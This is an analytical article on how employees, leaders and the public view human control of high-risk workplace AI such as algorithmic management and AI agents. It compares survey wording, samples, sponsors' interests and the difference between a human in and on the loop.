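# Human control of high-risk AI at work: what employees and leaders say they want, and what the rules require

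## What human control of high-risk AI at work means

Human control of AI at work means that a person can decide, change or stop what an AI system does. It matters most where a mistake can take away someone's job or pay or put them in danger, and most employees and most business leaders tell pollsters they want it in those cases. A typical survey question comes from Workday's *Closing the AI trust gap* (2024). A research firm surveyed both groups in 15 countries for Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, and most people in each group agreed that "any AI application with significant risks should remain under human control."

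The sentence is easy to agree with, partly because nearly every word in it has more than one reading. "Significant risks" could mean a car that steers itself or a program that rejects job applicants. The published question doesn't define the term. A separate question on regulation gave autonomous vehicles, healthcare and financial systems as examples of critical applications, but not hiring or dismissal, which the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, lists among its high-risk uses. "AI application" is also unclear, since much of the software that schedules or scores workers contains no AI. The "human" might be the manager who signs off on a decision, the worker it affects, or an auditor who reads a log a month later. "Control" could mean anything from making the decision oneself to being able to switch the system off. "Remain" implies that a person is in control now, which is doubtful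 wherever software already sets the shifts.

So two people can agree with the statement but want different things. One might want a manager to approve every dismissal, while the other would be content if a wrongly dismissed worker could complain to someone.

### AI that decides about workers, and AI that workers use

In one situation, software makes or shapes decisions about workers, such as whom to interview, who works Saturday, who is too slow and whom to dismiss. This is usually called algorithmic management. A survey of managers by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists 15 uses of it, including allocating schedules, tracking work speed, setting targets and sanctioning poor performance. A manager normally controls such a system, but the consequences affect other people. A company could therefore keep every one of these decisions under human control without giving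 the workers any control over them.

The other situation is AI that workers use or supervise in their own jobs. A radiologist reads scans with a tool that marks likely tumours. A clerk has customer records updated by an agent, an AI system that plans and carries out several steps by itself. Here the worker is in control, and an error mainly harms a patient or a customer, though the worker may well get the blame. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, stress that the user of an agent has two jobs at once. The clerk wants to get the records finished, but must also judge whether each step the agent proposes is accurate and safe, and what it might lead to.

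Oversight used to be a task for specialists such as pilots and control-room operators. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that a much wider range of people will oversee AI agents, in tasks where less is at stake. That seems right, and it means that many respondents who are asked about "human control" now exercise some of it every day.

The two situations need separate evidence, because we can infer little about one from an employee's answer about the other. She may want a human being to hear her case and decide on her dismissal. She may also want to check what her own agent has done to the records, because she needs a tool she can trust and correct.

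### Four levels of control

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) asked representative samples of Swiss adults how society should make certain decisions. It offered four answers: a human decides without AI; a human decides with advice from an AI system; an AI system decides, and a human checks and intervenes if necessary; or an AI system decides by itself.

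Suppose a warehouse uses software to count the items each worker picks per hour, and one man has been under target for six weeks.

When a human decides alone, the manager relies on what she has seen and on a talk with the employee, and the software plays no part. This level is harder to reach than it looks, because a manager who has already seen the software's ranking cannot forget it.

When a human decides with AI advice, the software recommends dismissing a worker and the manager decides whether to do it. She may know that he has been covering the bay with the heaviest goods. He keeps his job unless she decides to dismiss him.

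If the AI decides and a human can intervene, the software issues a dismissal notice that takes effect on Friday unless the manager cancels it. If she doesn't cancel it because she is on holiday or has forty such notices in her inbox, the employee loses his job.

If the AI decides alone, it ends the worker's contract, and no one at the company reviews the decision or has a chance to stop it. The worker can still complain or sue.

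The most important step is from advice to intervention, because the default changes there. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) uses this change to define two phrases that people often treat as interchangeable. With a human in the loop, the process produces no effective decision without that person's contribution. With a human on the loop, the process runs by default, and the person can prevent or alter the result. The practical test is what happens if the person does nothing. The two arrangements may look almost identical on a screen, with a button beside a name, but if the person forgets an email, the man keeps his job under the first and loses it under the second.

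Survey wording does not always make this distinction. The third answer option in the Swiss survey says a human should "always check the decision". The human is in the loop if the check has to come before the dismissal takes effect, and on the loop if it may come later. This option received about a quarter of the answers in 2023, but the results don't show which kind of check those respondents had in mind.

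A person on the loop can also intervene at different times. The manager might watch the notices as they appear and cancel one. She might instead review a month's dismissals and lower the target, which helps later workers but comes too late for the one already dismissed. Or she might set a rule beforehand, for example that the software may never dismiss anyone within a month of sick leave, which protects this worker only if somebody foresaw his case. Baum and Laux expect control through rules set in advance to matter more for AI agents, which can act too fast and on too large a scale for a person to correct each action.

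The level of human control over an agent can change from one action to the next. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user. When the user is an "approver", the agent involves them only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs a permission, and the user can set these conditions beforehand. When the user is an "observer", they can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. The clerk's agent might correct addresses without asking, wait for approval before deleting a customer record, and have no access to payroll, so human control has to be assessed separately for each kind of action.

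A person's position in the process also doesn't settle whether they have useful control. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that describing a human as in, on or next to the loop tells the reader very little about what that human can do. The paper draws on older automation research to distinguish loops that carry information from loops that carry control. A manager who receives a weekly list of the people the software has dismissed is well informed but has no control over the dismissals. Requiring her approval doesn't guarantee useful control either. If she approves two hundred recommendations in an afternoon without opening the files, she is still in the loop by any causal definition. Baum and Laux accept this, and argue that the right position is typically necessary for effective oversight but that the person also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it. Review that meets those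 conditions is called meaningful human involvement.

### Leaders, employees and people who are both

Surveys don't always separate leaders from employees where a reader might expect. Workday counts only top executives and directors as leaders. Department managers and supervisors count as employees, so the manager who would sign the warehouse worker's dismissal is in the same group as the worker. The OECD questioned mid-level managers and treated their answers as information about the firm. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the management consultancy McKinsey's yearly survey, in which the respondents who use AI in their own work include 654 top executives and 195 people who manage nobody. Its figures on how AI affects work therefore mostly reflect management's view.

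This matters for any claim that leaders and employees agree. If the survey counts people who operate algorithmic management as employees, their answers move the employee average towards managers' views, and the results may show less disagreement than if only warehouse workers were surveyed.

One person can also be a user, an overseer and a subject of AI in the same working day. A call-centre team leader might use an AI assistant to draft replies to customers in the morning, approve a rota drawn up by scheduling software at noon, and in the evening receive a performance score that another program has worked out from her team's calls. She may want freedom to use the assistant as she likes, a quick approval button for the rota, and a person responsible for her score. If she is asked about human control only once in a survey, her answer will probably depend on which of these roles she has in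 mind.

### What people say, what they choose and what oversight achieves

In the summer of 2023, about 40% of the Swiss respondents wanted only humans to make the decisions with the gravest effects, which Baumann and colleagues say include choosing which job applicants to interview. This is a serious preference, but these respondents stated it without having to read the CVs, pay someone to read them, or wait three more weeks for a reply.

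How people use AI at work is a separate question from what they say they want. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed adults. A fifth said that AI now handles at least one task that used to go to a colleague or contractor. Of the AI outputs they described, 66% were used unchanged or after minor edits. This does not necessarily conflict with wanting human control over high-risk decisions, because the survey covered ten common tasks, such as analysing data and maintaining records, and few of them resemble deciding whether to dismiss someone. Light editing may also mean that the output was good, and only 6% of outputs were used with no edits at all. The results are self-reported, so they are better evidence of what people do than stated wishes are, but weaker evidence than observing them at work.

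People's wishes and habits are weak evidence of whether human control works. Someone may want human review but skip it on a busy day, or do the review and miss the error. Mitchell and colleagues argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. They point to approval fatigue, in which users approve so many requests that they stop reading them, and to reviewers who lose the skills they need after relying on automation for a long time. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, so its claim about agents in particular is still partly a forecast. Researchers can test oversight directly by planting errors in a machine's output and counting how many the reviewers catch. Such experiments test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

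### How common AI is at work in late 2026

Estimates of AI use at work vary widely, mostly because researchers ask different people. The surveys compared in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) show that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work. Small firms explain part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses Census Bureau data from around the turn of the year, also finds that 18% of firms use AI in some business function, but the figure rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Fortune reported in December 2026, in "Goldman crunches the layoff math", that more recent Census figures put the share of firms at a quarter.

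Only a minority of workers use AI regularly so far. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 16% of US employees were using AI daily in August 2026, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that 30% of EU workers used AI for their job. Its survey dates from 2024 and 2025, so the share is very likely higher by now.

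Software that manages workers is older and, by some counts, far more common. In the OECD survey, 90% of US managers said that their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average was 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. A firm counted if it had a single tool, even one that only tracked working time or contained no AI. Across the six countries, 14% of firms used tools that sanction poor performance, the closest on the list to the warehouse example. Workers report lower rates than managers. The Joint Research Centre found that software automatically sets the schedules of 24% of EU workers and allocates the tasks of 21%.

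Agents are spreading fastest in large companies. Among McKinsey's respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said in mid-2026 that their organisation was scaling up agents, meaning it had gone beyond pilots, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Tinkoff and colleagues find the agents mostly in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. Human resources is not among the leading functions, so for now an office worker is more likely to supervise an agent than to have one decide on her contract.

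## Surveys that question both leaders and employees

In late 2023, the research firm FT Longitude surveyed 1,375 leaders and 4,000 employees for Workday about keeping risky AI under human control. They worked in 15 countries, all at organisations with 500 or more staff. Almost two-thirds were in Europe, the Middle East or Africa, and only 430 were in the Asia-Pacific region.

Workday's breakdown by business function is 44% IT, 40% finance, 13% human resources and 3% chief executives. These shares add up to 100%, leaving nobody in sales, production or logistics, although Workday also lists manual and technical workers among the employees. The breakdown may cover only the leaders. If it covers everyone, the survey left out most of the people whose shifts and targets are set by software.

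Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Workday counted a 4 or 5 as agreement. When the study came out, WARC's *Workers have some misgivings about AI, amid software scandal* and Tech Monitor both reported that 70% of leaders and 69% of employees agreed with keeping AI applications with significant risks under human control. Workday (2024) found that 70% of leaders and 66% of employees agreed with the other statement on control, that AI should allow for easy human review and intervention.

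The second statement covers all AI, including tools that suggest email subject lines. Leaders supported it exactly as much as the statement about significant risks, and employees supported it three points less. Perhaps people want someone to be able to step in wherever AI is used, or perhaps they barely noticed the words "significant risks". The second statement is also weaker in one respect, because software can be easy to override without anyone controlling it.

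Even if FT Longitude had drawn both samples at random, chance would produce small gaps between them. The standard error of a gap between two groups is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/n for each group, where p is the share who agree and n is the number of people. With p at 0.7, the sum is 0.21/1,375 + 0.21/4,000, and its square root is about 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. Two groups with identical views could easily differ by up to twice that, about 2.8 points, so the 1-point gap on human control is not evidence of a real difference. The 4-point gap on review and intervention is probably not due to chance alone, but it is small.

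This calculation makes the survey look more accurate than it is. Workday describes the respondents but not how FT Longitude found them. If they came from a panel of volunteers, as is common in business polling, differences between people who sign up and people who don't could shift the results by more than 1.4 points, and no formula gives the size of that error.

When asked about their own company, 42% of employees said it had no clear understanding of which systems should be fully automated and which need human intervention. Workday published no figure for leaders on this item. It compares the 42% with the 70% of leaders who want review and intervention, as though leaders were failing to act on their own principle, but the two figures come from different questions and different people. The 42% is still useful because it describes current conditions at work rather than what people want. In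 a company without that understanding, the manager in the warehouse example may not know whether anyone expects her to check the software's dismissals.

### How much the agreement is worth

Respondents had to decide for themselves which risks are significant. They could agree without accepting slower hiring, a larger wage bill or a less accurate decision in return for human control, so someone with a weak preference could choose 4 as readily as someone who would go on strike over the issue.

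The format also invites acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire gives them, especially if it sounds responsible and they want to finish. Survey researchers can test for this by giving half the sample a reversed statement, for instance that a high-risk AI system should decide by itself if it makes fewer mistakes than people do. If 70% agreed with the original and 50% with the reversed statement, at least 20% would probably have agreed with both. Workday published no reversed statement.

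If 20 of every 100 respondents would agree with anything, then 50 of the other 80, or about 63%, agreed because they meant it. Support among the rest would fall below half only if more than 40 of every 100 respondents agreed out of habit, so the majority is probably real. The match between leaders and employees is less certain, because two groups with the same habit of agreeing will look alike even if their considered views differ.

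Workday also doesn't give the split between 4s and 5s, or report how many of the remaining 30% chose the midpoint rather than disagreeing, so readers can't tell leaders who are undecided about human control from those who oppose it.

### The 93% of 2023 and the sponsor's interest

An earlier survey for Workday, *AI IQ* (2023), produced a much higher figure. The pollster Vanson Bourne interviewed 1,000 decision-makers in human resources, finance and IT in April and May 2023, and 93% thought it important for a human to "assist" AI when making significant decisions, rather than letting the technology make them alone.

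The wording is odd because it makes the human the assistant. Workday changed it when announcing the result in *Findings Reveal Business Leader Sentiment Around AI in the Enterprise* (2023). The announcement said 93% of leaders wanted humans to have oversight of significant decisions, and a summary line said they wanted humans "involved". The original item excludes only one of the four levels of control, the one where AI decides alone. A system that sent a manager forty automatic dismissal notices and gave her until Friday to cancel them would satisfy it. So the drop from 93% to 70% between the two surveys doesn't show that leaders lost interest in human control.

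The 2023 survey included no ordinary employees. Respondents ranged from board members to junior managers, and all had some part in choosing or buying business software, so they are the kind of people Workday sells to. Seventy-three percent of business leaders reported pressure to increase their use of AI, and 77% said their company would adopt more AI if the risk were lower. For these respondents, having a human in the process may be partly a condition of buying AI.

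Vanson Bourne, the firm that ran the survey, says on its project page, *AI IQ* (2023), that it produced summaries and an infographic for Workday's marketing, and that Workday used the results to position its brand as a leader in the future of work. The page gives the headline figure as 92%. This is no reason to think that anyone invented answers, but a sponsor can influence the questions, the wording and which results reach the press release. In the 2023 report, Workday describes good automation as software that makes recommendations while people stay in control of all decisions, so executives who agree that humans should stay involved are also agreeing with Workday's marketing message.

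Workday also has a legal reason to stress human control, because it has been sued in the United States over software that screens job applicants. If a customer's staff make the decisions, Workday can argue that the customer is responsible for them.

### Working with agents and working for them

The third survey, conducted by Hanover Research in May and June 2025, covered AI agents. Workday's *Research Reveals 75% of Employees Are Ready to Work with AI* (2025) reports that 75% of workers were comfortable with working alongside agents, 30% with being managed by one, and 24% with agents operating in the background without human knowledge.

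The word "workers" is misleading, because the note at the end of the same release describes the 2,950 respondents as full-time decision-makers and software implementation leaders. Computer Weekly's *Workday research* calls them IT decision-makers, and Security Management's *You're Not My Real Boss! Workers Balk at AI Agent Managers* calls them business leaders. So the survey can't show that employees and leaders agree about agents, and it provides no evidence about warehouse or call-centre staff. It shows that most of the people who choose and install such systems would not want to be managed by one.

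The same people were much more positive about AI organising work. Security Management reports that 80% thought it could benefit their organisation in scheduling and labour optimisation, and 75% in time and attendance, which are both standard functions of algorithmic management. A respondent could be uncomfortable taking orders from an agent and still approve of software that schedules shifts. One question was about personal comfort and the other about benefit to the organisation, and people answering for a company will tend to think of other people's shifts.

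Trust was highest for IT support and skills development, and lowest for hiring, finance and legal matters. Only 40% were comfortable with agents making critical financial decisions.

Workday reports that 36% of respondents whose organisations were exploring agents trusted their organisation to use them responsibly, compared with 95% of those whose organisations were further along. It interprets this as evidence that experience builds trust. Experience may well help, but companies that trusted agents from the start are more likely to have gone further with them, and a survey taken at one time can't show how much each explanation contributes. Respondents who have helped roll out agents are also, in effect, judging how responsibly they did their own work.

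### Human involvement, decision by decision

Questions about specific decisions are less vague than questions about "significant risks". The Harris Poll asked about specific decisions in a November 2025 survey for the staffing company Express Employment Professionals, which covered 1,002 people who make hiring decisions and 1,003 other adults in the United States. *Express Survey Finds AI's Real Workplace Debate* (2026) reports the results. The company's *Canadian Companies and Employees Still Prefer the Human Touch Over AI* (2026) reports a parallel Canadian poll of 504 hiring managers and 502 adults. The table gives the share of each group who wanted to keep people involved.

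| Decision or task | US hiring managers | US job seekers | Canadian hiring managers | Canadian job seekers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing crises or emergencies | 82% | 76% | 76% | 74% |
| Ethical practices and compliance | 82% | 73% | 72% | 68% |
| Employee disputes or grievances | 81% | 74% | 75% | 70% |
| Negotiating with other businesses | 80% | 70% | 73% | 66% |
| Performance reviews and feedback | 79% | 71% | 71% | 69% |
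| Determining who gets laid off | 76% | 71% | 70% | 67% |

For a later wave of the series, Express Employment Professionals defined job seekers as adults who are out of work and looking for a job, or employed and looking for a new one. If the 2025 poll used the same definition, its job seekers are not a cross-section of employees. They have been screened by employers more recently, and some have no job to lose.

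In both countries, hiring managers favored human involvement more than job seekers did in every row. This may be surprising, since a bad decision would hurt the job seekers. In the United States, where each sample had about a thousand people, the standard error of a gap is about 2 points, so the 5-point gap on layoffs is probably real. In Canada, the standard error is about 3 points, so the 3-point gap on layoffs could be due to chance. The rows are not independent tests, because the same people answered all of them.

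One possible explanation is that the table lists work managers do themselves, such as performance reviews, so managers who defend human involvement are partly defending their own jobs. Another is that some job seekers have had bad experiences with human managers and think software might treat them better. Express's figures don't show whether either explanation is right. Express also has a commercial interest in human involvement, since a staffing company earns money by having people match workers to jobs.

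The row on layoffs is the most relevant here. Among US hiring managers it has the lowest figure in the table, four points below negotiating a contract with another business, where nobody's livelihood is directly at stake. Job seekers rated the two about equally. In each US group, the six figures lie within six points of one another. Many respondents seem to have applied a general attitude to human contact at work without considering how badly each decision could hurt someone. However, Express printed only the items with the strongest support, so the full list may have varied more.

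"Involved" is also a weak word. It would cover a manager who chooses whom to lay off, and one who only delivers the news.

### How far people would let AI act alone

TeamViewer's *Path to the Autonomous Digital Workplace* asked people to choose between levels of control. TeamViewer sells software for remote access and IT support. Sapio Research surveyed 4,200 people in ten countries for the report in May 2026, half managers and half employees with no management role, a clearer split than Workday's.

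Respondents picked one of five arrangements. Of all respondents, 18% preferred to make every decision themselves, and 43% wanted AI to offer insights and recommendations but take no action. Another 28% would let AI act once they had reviewed and approved the action. Only 7% would accept actions that their IT team had approved beforehand, and 4% were comfortable with AI fixing problems in the background. TeamViewer combines the first two groups and reports that 61% want AI to take no independent action. With the third group included, 89% want a human in the loop, and CIO Dive reports that the other 11% are comfortable with AI actions they haven't reviewed and approved.

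In the same survey, TeamViewer also reports that 70% don't mind systems acting if they themselves can intervene, which is a human on the loop. If both figures refer to the whole sample, at least 31% of respondents gave both answers. The answers can be consistent, because people choosing among five arrangements name their favourite, while people considering a single arrangement only have to find it tolerable. Workday's statements each described a single arrangement too, which is one reason to treat its 70% as a measure of what people accept.

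A question about repairing IT faults let respondents tie human control to risk. The largest group, 40%, wanted a person involved when security, data or business operations could be affected. Another 31% wanted a person involved before any action, and 13% only if the AI failed. This supports the risk-based principle better than Workday's question does, because respondents chose it over both stricter and looser options. But these are risks to the business, and a preference about computer repairs may not carry over to dismissals.

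TeamViewer's survey also gives some idea of how much work human control takes. Respondents spent an average of two hours a week checking AI-generated work, and 39% said reviewing or correcting it added to their workload. Even so, only 56% often or always verified the output before relying on it.

Managers were more willing than employees to let AI work without human input. Sixty percent of managers were very or completely comfortable with this for automating simple, repetitive tasks, compared with 48% of employees. For monitoring systems and issuing alerts, the figures were 53% and 43%. With about 2,100 people in each group, the standard error of each gap is roughly 1.5 points, so sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain the gaps.

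### Trust in AI and in the employer

Leaders and employees agree on the principle of human control, then, but differ in how far they trust AI and the organisation that runs it. The size of that difference varies enormously from one survey to the next, and the sponsors have a stake in it. Workday calls what it found an "AI trust gap", TeamViewer calls its version an "AI Confidence Gap", and each offers help in closing it. (Unions commission polls too, with interests of their own.)

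The most dramatic figure comes from WalkMe, a company owned by SAP that sells software to guide staff through other software. In its press release *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026), WalkMe announced that 61% of executives trusted AI for complex, business-critical decisions, compared with 9% of workers, which would be a gap of 52 points.

The report behind the release, WalkMe's *The State of Digital Adoption 2026* (2026), describes the results differently. It gives 61% as the share of executives who trust AI for "complex work" and 9% as the share of workers who trust it enough to use it for "high-impact work", while 55% of workers trust it only for simple, non-critical tasks. The workers' figures look like separate answers to a multiple-choice question. If so, 9% chose the highest level of trust, while executives may only have had to agree with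 a statement. The report doesn't mention decisions in describing either the 61% or the 9%.

WalkMe does something similar with another pair of figures. In its report, 88% of leaders believe that employees have adequate tools, and 21% of employees *fully* agree. The press release leaves out the word "fully". According to an appendix to the report, the gaps generally compare executives' confidence with employees' agreement, and for one of the seven topics the two questions run in opposite directions.

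The two samples also differ in ways that would widen any gap. The 1,700 executives were responsible for their company's technology strategy and AI investment, so they were rating AI they had bought. The 2,050 workers were office and hybrid staff, and about a third of them had never used AI. If the 9% is a share of all workers, the figure is about 13% among those who had used AI.

The level of trust a survey measures also matters. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 survey by Kyndryl, an IT services company, in which only a quarter of business and technology leaders had complete trust in their AI systems. Yet more than four-fifths of those surveyed expected autonomous agents to make decisions with a material business impact within a year.

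Where leaders and employees answered the same question, the gap between them is much smaller. It is 12 and 10 points in TeamViewer's two comparisons, and 10 points in Workday's 2023 fieldwork, where 62% of leaders and 52% of employees welcomed AI. The questions differ and the surveys are more than two years apart, but a gap of around 10 points is better supported than one of 52. It is still much larger than the 1-point difference on human control.

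Trust in the employer shows a similar pattern, with one exception. In the Workday survey, 62% of leaders and 55% of employees were confident that their organisation would introduce AI in a responsible and trustworthy way, while 17% of leaders and 23% of employees lacked confidence that it put care for people ahead of speed. But 21% of leaders and 23% of employees doubted that it put employees' interests above its own, a difference that chance could explain.

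Some of the distrust may come from how little employees see of what their companies are doing about AI. Only 22% of employees said their company had shared guidelines on using AI responsibly, compared with 30% of leaders. Similarly, 24% of employees said their company was collaborating on AI regulation, compared with 36% of leaders. Leaders may be overstating what their companies do, or the companies may be doing it without telling staff. Either way, employees who haven't seen the rules have less reason to believe that a person is in control.

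Because leaders and employees differ in trust, they are likely to mean different things by the principle they share. A leader who thinks the software is usually right may be satisfied with a monthly review and an off switch. An employee who doubts both the software and the employer has more reason to want someone to check each decision before it takes effect. None of these surveys asked both groups to choose between these two arrangements for dismissals.

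Only 49% of TeamViewer's respondents said accountability is clear when autonomous systems make errors, and 21% worried about being held responsible for an AI system's mistake. CIO Dive links employees' greater sense of personal risk to their lack of control over how and when AI is deployed. An employee who expects to be blamed for the errors of a system she didn't choose has a reason to want the final say, even if she thinks the system is usually right.

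## Surveys of workers and the public

Polls of the general population reach people whom business surveys tend to miss, such as warehouse staff, the unemployed and pensioners. The largest on this subject is Special Eurobarometer 554, which the European Commission published as *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2024). The research company Verian interviewed 26,415 people in their mother tongues across the 27 EU countries in April and May 2024.

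Interviewers named five possible rules for digital technologies at work, including AI, and asked how important each would be. Of respondents, 74% thought it important to prohibit fully automated decision-making, including 40% who thought it very important, while 19% thought it unimportant. The ban ranked fourth, behind protecting workers' privacy (82%), involving workers and their representatives in the choice of technology (77%) and making personnel decisions more transparent (75%), and ahead of limiting automated monitoring (72%). Respondents did not have to accept any trade-off for a rule, and only ten points separate the most popular rule from the least, so much of the 74% may reflect general support for rules.

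The question also doesn't specify which decisions the ban would cover. Read literally, it would include routine ones such as reordering printer paper. It leaves unclear whether a dismissal is "fully automated" if a manager has a few days to cancel it. Respondents who want a human in the loop, approving each decision, and those who would accept a human on the loop, monitoring the system and able to intervene, could both have called the ban very important.

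### Firing, hiring and shifts

The same people judged eight uses of digital technology at work, and here their answers vary much more.

| Use | Negative view | Positive view |
|---|---|---|
| Firing workers automatically | 78% | 16% |
| Monitoring workers | 63% | 31% |
| Assessing performance | 57% | 36% |
| Selecting job applicants | 57% | 36% |
| Gathering additional information on applicants | 50% | 43% |
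| Handling workers' personal data | 49% | 44% |
| Allocating tasks or managing schedules | 44% | 49% |
| Improving safety and security | 25% | 67% |

More than half of respondents (54%) had a *very* negative view of automatic firing, about twice the share for monitoring or for selecting applicants. But firing was the only item on the list that included the word "automatically". The Commission's definition of digital technologies includes laptops, smartphones and video calls, so someone who approved of using them to select applicants may have pictured a recruiter using a computer. The 21-point difference between firing and selecting is probably due partly to the wording and partly to what the person stands to lose.

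Respondents disapproved of AI monitoring more than AI selection of job applicants, although monitoring alone doesn't put anyone out of work. Some apparently object to the intrusion as well as to any decision that follows from it. Putting a manager in charge of the decision would do little to address their objection to being watched.

Managers were the occupational group most likely to find each of the five rules important. For example, 87% of them thought it important to involve workers in the choice of technology, compared with 66% of people who look after a home. Along with other white-collar staff and the self-employed, managers also had the most positive views of most of the eight uses of the technology.

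Familiarity may partly explain this. Among managers, 74% said they knew how their employer used digital technologies to manage staff, compared with 53% of manual workers, and respondents who knew were much more likely to want workers involved (86% against 70%). People who struggle to pay their bills were the least positive about every use except automatic firing, yet they were less likely than better-off respondents to call the rules important. Answers to the question about rules partly reflect whether respondents have an opinion about rules at all.

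The European Commission's announcement of the results, *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), reported that a majority supports using robots and AI to make decisions at work. It doesn't mention that 74% thought a ban on fully automated decisions important. The majority it reported was the 53% of respondents who agreed that robots and AI *can* be used to make accurate decisions, and someone can believe that and still want a person to decide. Because the two figures add up to 127%, at least 27% of the sample must have both agreed with that statement and thought a ban important.

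### How EU countries differ

Support for the ban was lowest in Portugal (61%), Bulgaria (64%) and Cyprus (65%), and highest in Austria and Luxembourg (both 85%) and Belgium (81%). With just under 1,000 interviews per country on average, the standard error of a difference between two countries is about 2 points, so the 24-point gap between Portugal and Austria is too large to be explained by sampling error.

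In Portugal, 25% called the ban unimportant and the remaining 14% said they didn't know, twice the EU average of 7%. Among those with an opinion, support was about 71% in Portugal and 80% in the EU as a whole, which narrows the difference from 13 points to 9.

Countries that are wary of AI at work are not the ones that most want to restrict it. Portugal and Greece had the lowest share of people with a positive view of robots and AI in the workplace (48% each), yet Portugal was the least interested in a ban. Denmark had the highest share (86%), but only 2% of Danes viewed automatic firing positively. Swedes were the most positive about using digital tools to gather information on job applicants (68%), but 80% disliked using them to monitor workers and 95% disliked using them for automatic firing.

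In Romania, 50% approved of using the technology for safety, the most popular use in Europe, and 28% approved of using it to fire people automatically, the least popular. That is a gap of 22 points. In Finland the figures were 85% and 4%, a gap of 81 points. Romanians may mind automatic firing less, or more of them may have given similar answers down the whole list, which would make the country look more tolerant of automatic firing than it is. Poland had the highest approval of automatic firing, at 33%, but more than six in ten people there had a negative view of it.

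### Two polls for one union federation

In the United States, the highest figure for human control comes from a poll of voters that David Binder Research conducted in April 2026 for the AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions. The poll covered the protections in the federation's own AI programme. *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*, an article on the labour news site People's World, reports that 95% wanted to "require a human to be the final decision-maker" on any issues affecting individual workers and their employment.

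That wording calls for a human in the loop, but it doesn't rule out a manager who approves whatever the software recommends. It also covers any issue, even swapping a shift. In the version that the federation's president, Liz Shuler, gave the press, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026), the 95% want a human, "not a machine", to make decisions on hiring, firing and pay. Her version covers fewer issues but gives the human a stronger role.

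Accounts of the sample differ as well. People's World reports 1,164 registered voters, including 364 union members the pollster added so there would be enough to analyse, and a margin of error of 2.9 points. Broadband Breakfast reports "more than 1,200 workers". The usual formula for a simple random sample, 0.98 divided by the square root of the sample size, gives 2.9 points for 1,164 people and 2.8 for 1,200, so the smaller number fits the published margin. Who was polled matters more than the exact count. Registered voters include pensioners and exclude workers who aren't citizens, so they are not the same group as the "working people" in the AFL-CIO's press release, *New Polling*.

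The extra union members can't explain the result. People's World reports that the pollster weighted the sample, which normally means scaling such a group back to its true share. Even if the result were unweighted and all 364 union members had said yes, about 742 of the other 800 respondents (93%) would also have had to say yes.

The AFL-CIO, which sponsored the survey, is more likely to have influenced the results through the questions. It drew up the list of protections that respondents were asked about, and at least 75% approved of each one. Support was 95% for a human decision-maker, 94% for fighting misinformation and 75% for strengthening union contracts. Respondents therefore distinguished somewhat between protections, but nobody had to weigh a protection against its drawbacks.

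A second poll, by the progressive polling firm Data for Progress, produced a lower figure. The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* reports that 79% said AI shouldn't be used without meaningful human oversight. The AFL-CIO sponsored both polls, so sponsorship doesn't explain the 16-point difference. The questions' subjects might explain it, since the first poll asked about decisions affecting a person's employment, while the second apparently asked about any use of AI, including uses where few people care whether a human checks. The word "meaningful" might also have put off some respondents who were content with any kind of human check.

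But the Binder poll also found more support than Data for Progress on two other subjects that both polls covered: 94% against 85% for telling workers that AI is monitoring them, and 85% against 72% for giving workers a say in workplace technology. Since those gaps are 9 and 13 points, most of the 16-point gap on human control probably comes from something that affected the whole questionnaire, such as the answer scale, the introduction, or whether people could say they weren't sure.

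According to the AFL-CIO, Democrats and Republicans were only 3 to 6 points apart on transparency, human oversight and a voice for workers.

*New Poll* (2026), from the advocacy group Progress Michigan, reports that 92% of people in the state thought humans should have the final decision when AI is used at work, while 73% favoured laws to regulate workplace AI. At least 19% therefore wanted human control but didn't support a law. Some of them may trust employers to provide that control, or may dislike regulation.

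### People who aren't sure

In December 2022, the non-partisan Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 American adults about AI at work. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, so it doesn't rely on people who volunteer for polls. In *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers*, Rainie, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found that 71% opposed AI making the final hiring decision and 7% favoured it.

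Pew's figure is much lower than the AFL-CIO's 95%, but Pew let people answer that they weren't sure, and about 22% of the sample chose that option or skipped the question. Of those who took a side, 91% were opposed (71 out of 78). People who are unsure might split differently if pressed, so 91% only roughly estimates what Pew would have found without that option. Still, it suggests that a poll result can rise from about 70% to over 90% largely because "not sure" is left out.

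In Pew's survey, 55% of Americans opposed AI in firing decisions and 14% were in favour. Opposition was lower than for AI making hiring decisions, although losing a job is worse than failing to get one, because the firing question described a lower level of AI control. It asked about employers deciding whether to fire someone using job performance information that AI had collected and analysed, which leaves the decision with the employer. AI had a similar supporting role in two other questions. For promotions, 47% were opposed and 22% in favour, and for reviewing job applications, 41% were opposed. Across these three questions, opposition rose with the stakes, from applications to promotions to firing. More than half of Americans disliked even AI advice in a dismissal, which is a stricter position than asking for a human to have the final say.

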